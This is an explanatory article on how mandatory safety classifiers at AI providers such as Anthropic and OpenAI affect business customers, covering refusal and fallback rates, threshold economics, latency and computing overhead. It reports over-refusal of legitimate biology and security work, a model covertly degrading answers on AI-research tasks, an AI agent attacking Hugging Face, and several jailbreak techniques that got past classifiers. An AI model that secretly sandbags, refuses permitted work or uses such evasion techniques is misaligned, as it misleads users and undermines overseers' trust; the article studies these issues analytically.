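# What mandatory AI safety filters cost legitimate business customers

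## How a provider's safety filter reaches a customer's product

Many companies sell software that runs on another company's AI model. The company that runs the model, called the provider, sells access through an application programming interface (API), a connection that lets one program send text to another and get text back. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, are two of the main providers. The company that writes the product, called the integrator, might sell a code editor, a translation service or a tool that drafts clinical notes.

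AI providers run safety filters on customers' traffic to stop people from using a model for purposes such as developing a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. Ordinary customers cannot switch these filters off, and the filters affect lawful customers as well as criminals. A request from a hospital or a security firm may take longer, be answered by a weaker model, or get no answer. Customers who find this intolerable and have suitable hardware can download an open-weight model and run it on their own servers, where no provider can enforce filters.

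### From the user to the model and back

Suppose a nurse types a question about an unusual blood culture into a hospital app. The app adds the integrator's standing instructions (the system prompt), perhaps some pages from the patient's record, and the name of the model that should answer, then sends everything to the provider. A safety classifier, an automated system separate from the model's own judgement, screens the request for restricted subjects. The model then writes an answer, which a classifier also screens before the provider returns it to the app. Anthropic described such an arrangement in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with classifiers that monitored inputs and outputs for help with weapons of mass destruction.

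| Stage | What happens | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The app adds instructions and documents to the question and picks a model | Integrator |
| Input check | A classifier screens the request | Provider |
| Model | The model answers, or declines in its own words | Provider, though the integrator's prompt has some influence |
| Output check | A classifier screens the answer | Provider |
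| Return | The app shows the answer, tries another model or reports a failure | Integrator |

The middle rows are harder to tell apart in newer systems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, one of the company's most capable models, describes a small detector, called a probe, that reads the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. The probe screens all traffic and sends anything that looks related to cybersecurity to a second classifier, which is itself a language model. The two results together determine whether the system blocks the exchange. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers that assess each answer together with the conversation that led to it, because earlier systems that examined answers in isolation were vulnerable.

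The filter checks more than the nurse's words. Anthropic's developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, describes one category of block, on requests for the model's private reasoning, that may be triggered by text in a system prompt or tool description the user never sees. Because answers usually appear a few words at a time, a block can also arrive halfway through a reply, and Anthropic tells integrators to discard the partial reply.

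### Four ways to lose an answer

The model itself may decline a request, as providers train it to do in some cases. The refusal comes back as ordinary text, so the app will treat it like any other answer. Integrators have more influence over these refusals than over any other filtering on the provider's side, because the model reads the system prompt and may respond to an explanation of who the users are. Anthropic reported in its system card that Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 but with looser filters, rarely declined harmless requests on sensitive topics. If the same is true of customers' requests, most of the lawful work blocked on Fable is blocked by the classifiers, not the model.

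When a classifier blocks a request, a system separate from the model stops the exchange, and the app receives a refusal notice instead of an answer, even if the model might have answered. Sending the same request to the same model again usually produces another refusal, according to Anthropic's guide. Providers can also intervene without blocking the request. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains that when a classifier detects a possible attempt to write spam or malware, the company can add instructions to the system prompt to steer the answer. The integrator then gets a reply shaped partly by instructions it did not write.

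With a fallback, another, usually less capable model answers the request that the classifier stopped. In Anthropic's API, the integrator has to ask for this, either by accepting the model Anthropic recommends or by naming up to three of its own choice. If the substitute is overloaded, the refusal stands. After a fallback, Anthropic's servers send later turns of the same conversation straight to the substitute for about an hour, so one flagged question can leave a user with a weaker model for the rest of the discussion. OpenAI offers something similar for certain GPT-5.6 models in its coding tool Codex, but the user has to make the switch.

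Account suspension is the most serious of the four because it also blocks plainly harmless requests. Under the rules OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, an organisation whose traffic repeatedly crosses a high-risk threshold gets errors and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI ends the organisation's access to the model. An integrator with thousands of users can therefore lose its service because of a few of them. The main protection is a "safety identifier", a stable code for each end user that the integrator attaches to requests so that OpenAI can cut off one person without affecting the rest. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* states that without identifiers, the company may temporarily revoke access for the entire organisation. Customers can appeal against these cybersecurity limits through support, but OpenAI says it currently cannot reverse blocks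 on individual identifiers under the GPT-5 rules.

### The case of Claude Fable 5

Many customers encountered all of this within one summer through Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. It uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic supplied with fewer safeguards to a small group of trusted organisations.

- 9 June 2026: Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. In the launch post, Anthropic said that flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry would go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. So would attempts at distillation, which means training a rival model on Claude's answers.
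- 12 June: The US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that the Commerce Department had used national security export controls. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.
- 1 July: Fable 5 returned, the day after the government lifted the controls, with a new cybersecurity classifier.
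- 7 August: Anthropic narrowed the biology filter, which in the company's tests cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%.
- 1 September: Anthropic released the successor, Fable 5.1. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session.

The filters remain in later versions. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* says the current model still routes many flagged cybersecurity and biology queries to less capable models.

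The June episode shows that a provider can face pressure to loosen and tighten its filters at the same time. Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's filters, getting the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government pulled the model within three days of its release, after learning of their report. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) noted that many users had already complained that the same filters were too broad. Anthropic later tested weaker models, including some from competitors, and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities.

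### Why the boundary includes a safety margin

A classifier estimates how likely an exchange is to be harmful without being able to observe the user's intent, and the provider chooses the likelihood at which blocking begins. Anthropic deliberately sets this threshold low. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company tunes its classifiers to block some requests it knows are probably benign, so that only requests that look clearly safe get through. It calls the band of these blocked requests the safety margin.

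Comparing expected losses shows why a provider would do this. Let *p* be the probability that a request is harmful, *H* the loss from allowing a harmful request and *B* the loss from blocking a harmless one. The expected loss is *pH* if the provider allows the request and (1 − *p*)*B* if it blocks it, so blocking has the smaller expected loss whenever *p* is greater than *B*/(*B* + *H*). If a provider judges a miss to be 1,000 times as bad as a wrongful block, the threshold is 1 in 1,001, and the provider will block a request that is 99.8% likely to be harmless. That ratio is invented, but *H* rises and the threshold falls as models grow more capable, which fits what Anthropic did. The company made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than in any earlier launch, and gave Fable 5.1's stronger hacking skills as its reason for a wide margin there too. The calculation also leaves out who bears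 the losses. The provider sets the threshold, but customers bear much of *B* and the victims of an attack would bear most of *H*.

The margin also helps against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a filter. Many jailbreaks unlock one narrow behaviour. With a wide margin, an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only material that was probably harmless anyway.

Narrowing the margin with the same classifier lets more legitimate requests through, but also more of the harmful ones that resemble them. Anthropic's June repair had the opposite effect. The new classifier blocked the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. A more accurate classifier reduces this trade-off but takes time to build. For the August change, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define restricted content,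 consulted experts, produced new training data and retrained the classifier, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The company says that waiting for this work before launch would have delayed the model by weeks or months.

Filters also divert some lawful work deliberately. Virology, toxicology and molecular design are dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge serves medicine and weapons, and after August Anthropic still intended Fable 5 to pass such requests to a weaker model. Anthropic's system card defines false positives as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block", so diverting a vaccine researcher's question counts as a correct block. Measuring the cost to customers requires the ordinary definition, which counts any legitimate request that a safeguard blocks or diverts as a false positive. A provider can also change what it intends to block. Anthropic's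 *Made with Fable 5.1* attributes a 60% drop in cybersecurity false positives partly to a decision to let the model look for software vulnerabilities, so some of the drop came from a more permissive policy rather than more accurate detection.

### What a low refusal rate can hide

The refusal rate is the share of all requests that are declined, rightly or wrongly. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate requests that are declined. A provider can measure the refusal rate just by counting, but measuring the false positive rate requires someone to decide which requests were legitimate.

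Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early version of the system raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, in a random sample of 5,000. The sample came from free and paying users of Claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat service, and not from integrators. In later Anthropic research, Cunningham and colleagues reported a refusal rate of 0.05% on ordinary traffic for a newer design. Wrongful refusals cannot exceed 0.05% of that traffic overall, but the rate in any one line of work could be much higher.

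In a hypothetical case, biology makes up 1% of a provider's traffic, and the filter blocks 5% of biology requests and nothing else. The provider correctly publishes an overall refusal rate of 0.05% (0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005). But a company that sells software to biology laboratories, and sends only biology requests, has 5% of its requests blocked, which is a hundred times the published rate.

Tests of Fable 5 around its launch found very different rates of safety intervention. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis saw the model fall back on roughly 8% of tasks in a broad index, mostly on science questions. Vals AI, another testing firm, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Anthropic said at launch that safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions. All three figures are correct,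 but an integrator in biology or security would have learned little from Artificial Analysis's or Anthropic's.

The session figure is harder to interpret because a session can contain many requests. This matters especially for agents, which are programs that call the model repeatedly to work through a long task. If each request independently has a 0.05% chance of being blocked and an agent makes 200 requests to finish a job, the chance that all of them pass is 0.9995^200, or about 90.5%, so the chance that at least one will be blocked is about 9.5%. At 1,000 requests, that chance rises to about 39%.

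The weak assumption is that the filter blocks each request independently. Requests within one job share a subject and much of their text, so a filter that stops one is likely to stop the next. Anthropic keeps a conversation on its substitute model for this reason, to avoid paying for attempts that would predictably fail again. This clustering lowers the share of jobs that meet any block. If a job's requests all passed or all failed together, only 0.05% of jobs would be affected, but those would fail completely. Real workloads fall somewhere between 0.05% and 9.5%, depending on the subject of the work and how the integrator has built the agent. For instance, an agent may hand parts of its task to subordinate agents, and according to Anthropic's guide, a fallback set for the main request does not carry over to model calls made while a tool is running.

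## Three views on whether the costs are justified

Providers of mandatory filters, relying mainly on averages across all their traffic, argue that the costs are small and falling, and that customers would have waited longer for a powerful model without the filters. Critics mostly point to the effects in one line of work. Many integrators and security teams say that filters hinder people who follow the rules, while attackers can use something else. A group of security researchers blames the use of one rule for every task and customer, and the providers' own programmes for vetted users suggest that providers partly agree.

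### Providers: a broad filter now or a precise one later

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, its first model of this strength, only to a limited group of cyber defenders and companies that run critical software. It said a general release would have to wait for safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse. So when Anthropic released Fable 5 with broad filters in June, the alternative for most customers was no model of that class at all. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) still gives the strong safeguards as the reason Anthropic can offer Fable to everyone.

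Anthropic knowingly made this trade in biology. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, because a classifier that could separate dangerous biology from the rest was not ready. Dangerous and legitimate work are hard to tell apart. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from toxic components of snake venom. In one of Anthropic's launch tests, models of this class beat specialised protein models at predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus shell used in gene therapy. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor capabilities available nowhere else, and it expects sophisticated actors to disguise weapons work as ordinary research.

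If Anthropic had waited for the better classifier, a biologist would have spent those weeks using the older Opus 4.8 for everything. With the early release, the same biologist used Opus 4.8 for biology and Fable 5 for everything else, and an accountant used Fable 5 for nearly everything. On these assumptions, the early release left nobody worse off than a delay would have, including the people whose work the filter blocks most.

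But the argument depends on the fallback working. The Next Web's *Access versus catastrophe* reported that harmless requests tripped the filters and that some sessions stopped mid-task. An integrator whose product halts halfway through a job might have done better to stay on the old model. The argument also applies only to the weeks of waiting. For the dual-use biology that Fable 5 still diverted after the August repair, Anthropic has to justify the filter by the danger of the work, because speed is no longer a reason.

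Providers can point to improvement since launch. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that, by Anthropic's count, Fable 5.2 blocked roughly 55% fewer requests than its predecessor. Blocks fell by about 60% in cybersecurity and about 40% in biology, and Anthropic says the filters are no less robust. If Fable 5.1 kept the 85% cut in biology fallbacks that Anthropic made in August, a further 40% cut would leave roughly 9% of the launch level (0.15 × 0.6). Each biology block also does less harm to customers than it did in June, because the substitute is now the newer Opus 5.

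Anthropic took the November figures from early testing on its own products: the Claude.ai chat service, the coding tool Claude Code and Cowork. Integrators who send different traffic through the API may see a smaller or larger change. The trend also looks less favourable across models than within the Fable line. Opus 4.6, an earlier Claude model, had no cybersecurity filter that blocked requests. Anthropic acknowledged in its system card for Fable 5.1 that the model's safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. Costs have fallen after launch, but a more capable model can launch with higher costs.

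OpenAI applies extra automated checks to the API models it rates highest for hacking ability. It expects the checks to affect "only a small portion of traffic", but concedes that they are still being calibrated and may occasionally flag legitimate security research or defensive work. OpenAI gives no figure for the portion affected, and it may be higher for a security firm.

Anthropic's restriction on AI research shows that a filter can ship quickly and affect very few requests but still be unacceptable to customers. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that a paragraph in the model's 319-page system card disclosed that Fable 5 would deliberately weaken its answers, without telling the user, when it detected work on building frontier AI models. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Willison (2026), a software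 developer, quoted on his blog the company's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard, so making it robust takes time, whereas a hidden one can be narrower and ship quickly with very few false positives. The day after launch, Anthropic said it had made the wrong trade-off and would make the restriction visible.

### Integrators and defenders: filters bind the people who obey them

Critics were angry about the hidden restriction for reasons that had little to do with how many requests it affected. Nathan Lambert, an open-models researcher, objected to losing access to leading models "in an under the table fashion", as Goldman reported. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while hampering everyone else who tried. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy had greatly strengthened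 the argument that AI safety is hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, worried about researchers who build AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

Howard's objection is strongest where the provider competes with the customers it filters, as it plainly does in AI research and may do in some security work. According to Pogorelec, enterprise customers can use the less restricted Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, Anthropic's own code-scanning product, without joining the company's verification programme for security work. An integrator that wants to build a rival scanner on Mythos, however, has to apply for access. In most other fields, the provider also loses business when it wrongly blocks a request, so self-interest is a weaker explanation for those blocks.

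Security teams have a different complaint, which Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, called "the asymmetry problem". After an AI agent broke into its systems in July 2026, its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the providers' filters blocked them. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that investigators have to submit the attacker's real commands and malicious code, so their requests contain the same material as an attack. The attacker was bound by no usage policy, whatever model it used. Hugging Face advised other companies to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own servers before an incident. It added that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

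Andrew Ng, who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, drew a broader conclusion in a letter to its readers, *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026). By the time he wrote, the attacker appeared to be an agent OpenAI had been testing. Ng argues that the episode reverses the usual warning about open models, because one company's closed model launched an attack, other closed models refused to help the victim, and an open-weight model did the work they had refused. He accepts that models should refuse some requests, such as detailed directions for hurting someone or for clearly criminal acts. Beyond that, he would emphasize responsible use, since whether a hammer helps or harms depends more on its user than on how it was made. He also accuses some people working on AI safety of stoking fear to win regulation that suits them.

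The incident is good evidence that filters can obstruct a defender at a bad moment, but weaker evidence that criminals simply switch models, because it did not involve a criminal choosing a model.

Ng's team later had the same problem in routine work. They asked Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to review the security of OpenWorker, an open-source AI agent that Ng had helped to build. One review stopped early, and the other could have continued only with a less capable model, so the team finished the work with two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2. Ng writes in *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* (2026) that he cannot think of any security benefit in refusing to help people find flaws in their own code. A provider could reply that it has no way to know whose code it is. OpenWorker's code is public, so an attacker looking for flaws could send the same files with the same instructions.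 Ng answers that it is better for a maintainer to find the flaws before an adversary does, which is persuasive if the adversary already has another model good enough to find them.

The loss comparison that sets a filter's threshold can include that condition if the harm *H* counts only what blocking prevents. If a share *s* of attackers would find an equally good model elsewhere, the threshold becomes *B*/(*B* + (1 − *s*)*H*), where *B* is the loss from a wrongful block. With the invented ratio of 1,000 to 1 between a miss and a wrongful block, the threshold is about 0.1% if no attackers can switch, about 1% if 90% can, and about 9% if 99% can. The availability of other models can therefore justify a much narrower filter, but it removes the case for filtering only when practically every attacker has an equally good alternative.

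How many attackers could get the same help elsewhere probably differs by field. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the software flaws at issue in the June dispute over Fable 5. In biology, however, it claims that Fable 5 offers help an attacker couldn't find anywhere else.

The fields also differ in how quickly defenders can respond. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies had signed a letter defending open-weight models. Google and OpenAI signed it too, although both sell closed models. Amodei agreed with much of the letter but disputed its claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He argued in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models* that a capable model might help someone weaponize a virus quickly with widely available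 materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. A software maintainer can often fix a flaw soon after finding it, so Ng's case is much stronger for code than for viruses, and most of his examples are about code.

### Judging the task and the customer instead of the topic

Both sides mostly argue about how strict a filter should be, but Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, criticise how it sorts requests. Most of them worked at the AI security firm Irregular, and the UK AI Security Institute paid for part of the work. They argue that broad bans on topics restrict defenders too much, while rules that rely on the user's stated purpose are easy to get around. In one test, they asked three leading models to search a company's cloud storage for files that might hold passwords, copy them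 and erase the activity logs. All three refused the request with one introduction and complied with another, although the requested actions were identical.

Their framework sets stated intent aside and rates what the model would actually do, on five properties.

| Property | What it measures | Ratings, from lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of the work of an attack the model would do | Almost none, minimal, meaningful, full or nearly full |
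| Offensive risk | How much harm could follow if the user had bad intentions | Negligible, low, medium, high, critical to catastrophic |
| Technical complexity | How much security expertise the answer would show | Non-expert, apprentice (1–3 years), practitioner (3–10 years), expert (10 years or more) |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve an organisation's protection | Negligible, moderate, significant, essential |
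| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often honest users would make such a request | Extremely rare, quite uncommon, occasional, quite common, extremely common |

How much a model contributes to an attack depends on what the user asks it to do, even when the requests concern the same private code. Checking the code for syntax errors contributes almost nothing. Looking for common vulnerabilities contributes a little, since an attacker would still have to work out how to exploit them. Writing working exploits as well makes a meaningful contribution, and if the model also finds targets and runs the exploits against them, it does nearly all the work. A topic filter that blocks "vulnerabilities" would treat the last three requests alike.

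Linder and colleagues estimate an answer's danger from how much it raises an attacker's chance of success, which they judge by its contribution and complexity, and from the harm a successful attack would do. They judge danger one answer at a time because a small fraction of attacks causes most of the damage. They estimate the value to defenders across all users, based on the benefit of an answer and how often honest people need it. Complexity matters to both estimates because an expert-level answer helps unskilled attackers as well as small firms that cannot afford an expert.

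The ratings can differ for requests that look almost the same. Linder and colleagues compare two questions about making a program start automatically, one on a Windows computer and the other on a Cisco Meraki network device. MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, puts both in the same category. The framework rates the Windows request as low-risk, simple and quite common, but the Cisco request as medium-risk, expert-level and quite uncommon, partly because such devices have weaker intruder detection.

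A provider could adopt all this and still block a great deal of lawful work. Linder and colleagues' strictest example policy allows only requests with low risk and at least moderate defensive benefit. It would block their Windows request because the defensive benefit is negligible, even though honest users often need the answer. The framework helps a provider see what it is giving up, but the provider must still choose the threshold.

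Linder and colleagues' ratings do favour the requests that Hugging Face and Ng's team made. They give analysing network logs for signs of intrusion as an example of significant defensive benefit, and they class scanning one's own code as quite common. Many policies built on these ratings would probably have allowed both requests.

Security testers and criminals may word a request for an exploit identically, so whether to allow it depends partly on who is asking. Linder and colleagues leave identity out of the five properties but suggest, as an extension, looser limits for users who have passed stronger checks. OpenAI began piloting such a scheme in February, which it announced in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). In one of its examples, a user asks GPT-5.5 for a working exploit of a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. The default version flags the chat,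 or declines and offers a scanner and detection rules instead. OpenAI directs people who need more for authorised work to the programme. Anthropic's split between Fable and Mythos rests on the same idea, so the current disagreement with providers is about how finely they should draw the distinctions and how easily a customer can qualify.

The framework has practical weaknesses too. Linder and colleagues had experts label requests by hand, which a provider would need to automate for live traffic. Even the experts disagreed about some ratings, and their estimates of how often honest users make a request depended heavily on where they had worked. A more serious problem is that the framework rates each request alone. An attacker can split an operation into small pieces that each look harmless, as attackers did in a cyber-espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025. This gives providers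 some reason to keep a wide margin, since a filter that responds to the subject of a request may catch pieces that a finer test would pass.

### The facts in dispute

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much inconvenience is acceptable for a small reduction in the risk of a catastrophe. Much of it depends on five questions of fact.

1. **How large are the costs?** Providers have mostly published how often filters trigger, which is a poor measure of lost work. If Fable 5 hands a question about a blood test to Opus 5 and Opus 5 answers it well, the customer loses little. A security team that cannot analyse a break-in may lose hours while the intruder is still active.

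2. **Where do they fall?** A low average would support the providers if the blocks were spread thinly across customers. If a few professions bear most of them, those customers pay for everyone else's early access, and the case for treating them differently becomes much stronger.

3. **Can customers see and predict them?** An integrator that knows a filter will stop virology can send that work to another model from the start. One that cannot predict blocks has to build for failure everywhere. After the dispute over hidden limits, Anthropic promised that its API would return a reason when it refused a flagged request, as Willison quoted, but a reason after the event may not help a customer foresee the next block.

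4. **Do customers leave?** Hugging Face and Ng's team moved particular tasks to open-weight models, which is a long way from moving a whole business. Hall, in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, connects the growing popularity of Chinese open-weight models with the limits of safeguards that developers control. Popularity alone cannot show that filters drove the change, because customers may also want lower prices or control over their data.

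5. **Does leaving raise total risk?** Anthropic warns that safeguards are hard to apply to open-weight models and that nobody can withdraw the weights after release. But Amodei also argued that banning American businesses from using such models would do nothing to prevent misuse, because bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. By the same reasoning, a hospital that moves to its own servers adds no new attacker. It may still add a new target: CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes weaknesses that an outsider could turn against the hospital's own system.

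## Delay and computing cost added by filtering

Filters block a small share of requests but have to check all of them, so they can raise prices or slow responses even for customers who never see a refusal. The provider pays for the extra computation and can pass that expense on through its prices. Filtering can also add latency, the time a user spends waiting. Computing use and latency don't always rise together. A check that runs while the model is still writing uses computing power but may not delay anyone. Holding back a finished answer delays the user without requiring extra computation.

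### Where the waiting comes from

A model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a short word or a piece of a longer one. Microsoft's *Performance and latency*, a guide for customers who use OpenAI's models through the Azure cloud service, gives a formula for the response time:

total time = time to first token + (time between tokens × number of tokens)

A person watching a reply appear on screen mostly notices the time to first token, while a program that needs the whole reply before it can act is delayed by the total response time.

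If the provider checks a request before passing it to the model, the check adds directly to the time to first token. *Protect* (2025), which describes a filter for business use, reports a median of 65 milliseconds for a decision on text. A provider can hide this delay by starting the model and the check at the same time and holding the answer until the check finishes. Writer, which sells AI software to businesses, explains in its developer documentation that the user then waits longer only if the check is slower than the model. But the model uses some computing power on requests that the check later rejects.

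Checking the answer is harder, because users want to read it as the model writes it. By default, Azure holds back each stretch of text until it has been checked. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, does much the same by default, and its *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* acknowledges that this adds some latency. Text then arrives in bursts. AI SDK's developer help page *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream* describes Azure's streaming as slow and in big chunks, and says users have fixed this by switching to Azure's asynchronous filter.

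In asynchronous mode, the app shows each token immediately while the filter runs in the background. According to Microsoft's *Content streaming*, filtering then adds no latency, but the signal to stop can arrive as late as about 1,000 characters after the offending text. The user may already have read a long paragraph that the app then has to remove. Microsoft recommends this mode for internal development tools and creative writing assistants, and the slower default for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries, which would probably include a hospital's app.

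None of these companies says how long the delay is. Microsoft says that filtering adds latency and that customers might consider disabling it for some low-risk applications to gain speed, though they must apply for approval first. No independent measurement of the delay from any major provider's live filter appears to exist. Outsiders would find the delay hard to measure because customers who cannot switch a filter off have no unfiltered version for comparison. Azure's two streaming modes would allow a partial comparison.

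### Measurements from the laboratory

In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated 160-token replies checked in 16 chunks of about ten tokens by their own filter, which took 36 milliseconds per check. Pausing the model for every check added 576 milliseconds to the reply (16 × 36). When the model wrote the next chunk during each check, the added delay fell to 36 milliseconds, because only the final check had nothing to overlap with. Both arrangements ran the same 16 checks, so overlapping them with writing saved no computing power. When the model wrote 320 tokens a second, it outpaced the filter, and the delay with overlapping rose to 102.5 milliseconds.

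Some filters are much faster. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) reports that a range of filters needed 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision, less time than a small and a large Llama model took, on average, to write one token. A provider can evidently build a filter whose delay most users would barely notice. But these were research systems, and a provider's live filter may be larger and has to run on hardware that also handles many other customers' requests.

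Frequent checks also give a filter more chances to stop a harmless answer. Yu and colleagues counted how often a filter flagged a safe reply at any point while the model was writing it. Their own filter flagged an average of 7.41% of safe replies across five safety test sets, and GPT-5.5, used as a filter, flagged 7% to 29% depending on the set. Ordinary traffic contains far fewer borderline cases, so these rates do not apply to live products.

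### Slower service for flagged accounts

Some delays affect only certain customers. When OpenAI suspects that a user is breaking its rules, it may hold back the entire streamed answer while it runs additional checks. If the answer fails those checks, the user sees none of it.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, it said that an account making many risky-looking requests about cybersecurity or biology could have additional safety checks run on all its requests, whatever the subject, until the pattern stopped. A security analyst could then wait longer for help with a spreadsheet. Users could avoid the additional checks by switching to a weaker model that OpenAI offered. OpenAI's current help page, *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, still warns that a check can slow a response but doesn't say by how much.

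### Anthropic's two generations of classifiers

Anthropic has published much more about computing cost. Its first *Constitutional Classifiers*, from 2025, are named after a "constitution", a written list of what the model may and may not help with. The list allows recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. Anthropic used Claude to generate a large set of artificial requests and answers from the list, including translations and imitations of known jailbreaks. It then trained one classifier to screen requests and another to screen answers.

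In a test with 10,000 artificial jailbreak prompts, a pair of classifiers cut the share of successful jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Running the model with the classifiers took 23.7% more computing power than running it alone. The overhead was this large because the classifiers were language models too. Anthropic estimated separately that using Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, to screen traffic for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet raises the cost of running Sonnet by about 25%.

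Attackers later found ways around the pair. Some scattered a forbidden question across a piece of computer code, and others got the model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings". Anthropic first responded with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request, but this used 50% more computing power than the old pair. The version it settled on, which it published in January 2026, works in four steps:

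1. While Claude writes, a probe scores the exchange by multiplying the model's internal numbers, or activations, by fixed weights and adding them up. For one open-weight model, Cunningham and colleagues put this at about 377,000 operations per token, against about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.
2. The system keeps a running average of the probe's scores, so that a single odd word does not raise an alarm.
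3. If the score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. This happened to about 5.5% of traffic.
4. The system combines the two scores, giving the probe 55% of the weight and the classifier 45%, and uses the result to decide whether to block.

It is acceptable for the probe to be oversensitive because it cannot block anything alone. It flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so scientists' requests probably go to the second stage more often than other people's. Cunningham and colleagues give no delays in seconds, so it is unclear whether scientists also wait longer.

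The paper compares the final system with three earlier designs:

| Design | Computing power (first-generation design = 100) | Traffic reaching a second stage | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, rebuilt for comparison | 100 | No second stage | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | No second stage | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | About 10% | 0.036% |
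| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | About 5.5% | 0.050% |

The 3.5 in the last row is a percentage of the old filter's computing power. Multiplying it by that filter's 23.7% overhead gives about 0.8% of the model's own computing power, close to the roughly 1% reported in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. If a provider passed on the whole cost, a customer who would otherwise pay $10,000 a month would pay about $2,370 extra for the first generation of filters and $100 for the second.

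Anthropic calculated the 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0, an expensive model. The second-stage classifier costs the same whichever model it protects, so the percentage would be higher on a cheaper model. The figure covers only filters against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Fable's filters also cover cybersecurity and may cost more.

Anthropic's second-generation filter refused just under a third fewer queries than the first-generation design when both ran on production traffic. Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the first-generation design and found that it refused 0.073% of queries, while the new system flagged 0.05% during a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both intermediate designs refused less than the final one. Anthropic describes the new rate as 87% lower than the original 0.38%, but the two figures aren't comparable, because the 0.38 was a rise in percentage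 points over unfiltered Claude and was small enough to be due to chance. The second generation improved mainly by using less computing and resisting attacks better.

### The delay after a fallback

A request that triggers the filter takes longer than one that passes, even if another model answers it. When Anthropic's API switches to a substitute model before any text has appeared, the wait for the first words includes the time spent on the declined attempt. If the filter blocks a streamed reply partway through, the substitute continues from the text already on screen, so the user loses less time. Without streaming, the substitute starts the reply from the beginning.

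After the original model declines, the conversation stays with the substitute model for about an hour, which avoids repeating the delay. Anthropic does not guarantee this, and the conversation may return at any time to the original model, which may decline again.

### A latency budget

The table below applies these delays to one chat reply. It assumes that the first token takes 0.8 seconds, that each further token takes 20 milliseconds and that the reply has 300 tokens, or a little over 200 words. A declined attempt is assumed to take as long as a normal wait for the first token, and the substitute model is assumed to be as fast as the original. The filter times come from the laboratory tests above: 65 milliseconds to check the request and 36 milliseconds to check each ten-token chunk or, in one row, the whole reply. A live filter could be faster or slower.

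| Arrangement | First words appear | Reply complete |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.8 s | 6.8 s |
| Request checked first, answer unchecked | 0.9 s | 6.9 s |
| Request checked, answer checked while the model writes | 1.1 s | 6.9 s |
| Request checked, model pauses for each check of the answer | 1.1 s | 7.9 s |
| Request checked, whole answer held for one check | 6.9 s | 6.9 s |
| Request declined, then a fallback with checks while the model writes | 2.0 s | 7.8 s |

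Holding the whole answer until the filter has checked it barely changes the total response time, but the user waits almost seven seconds instead of one before any text appears. That delay would irritate someone using a chat window but wouldn't matter for a program that translates documents overnight.

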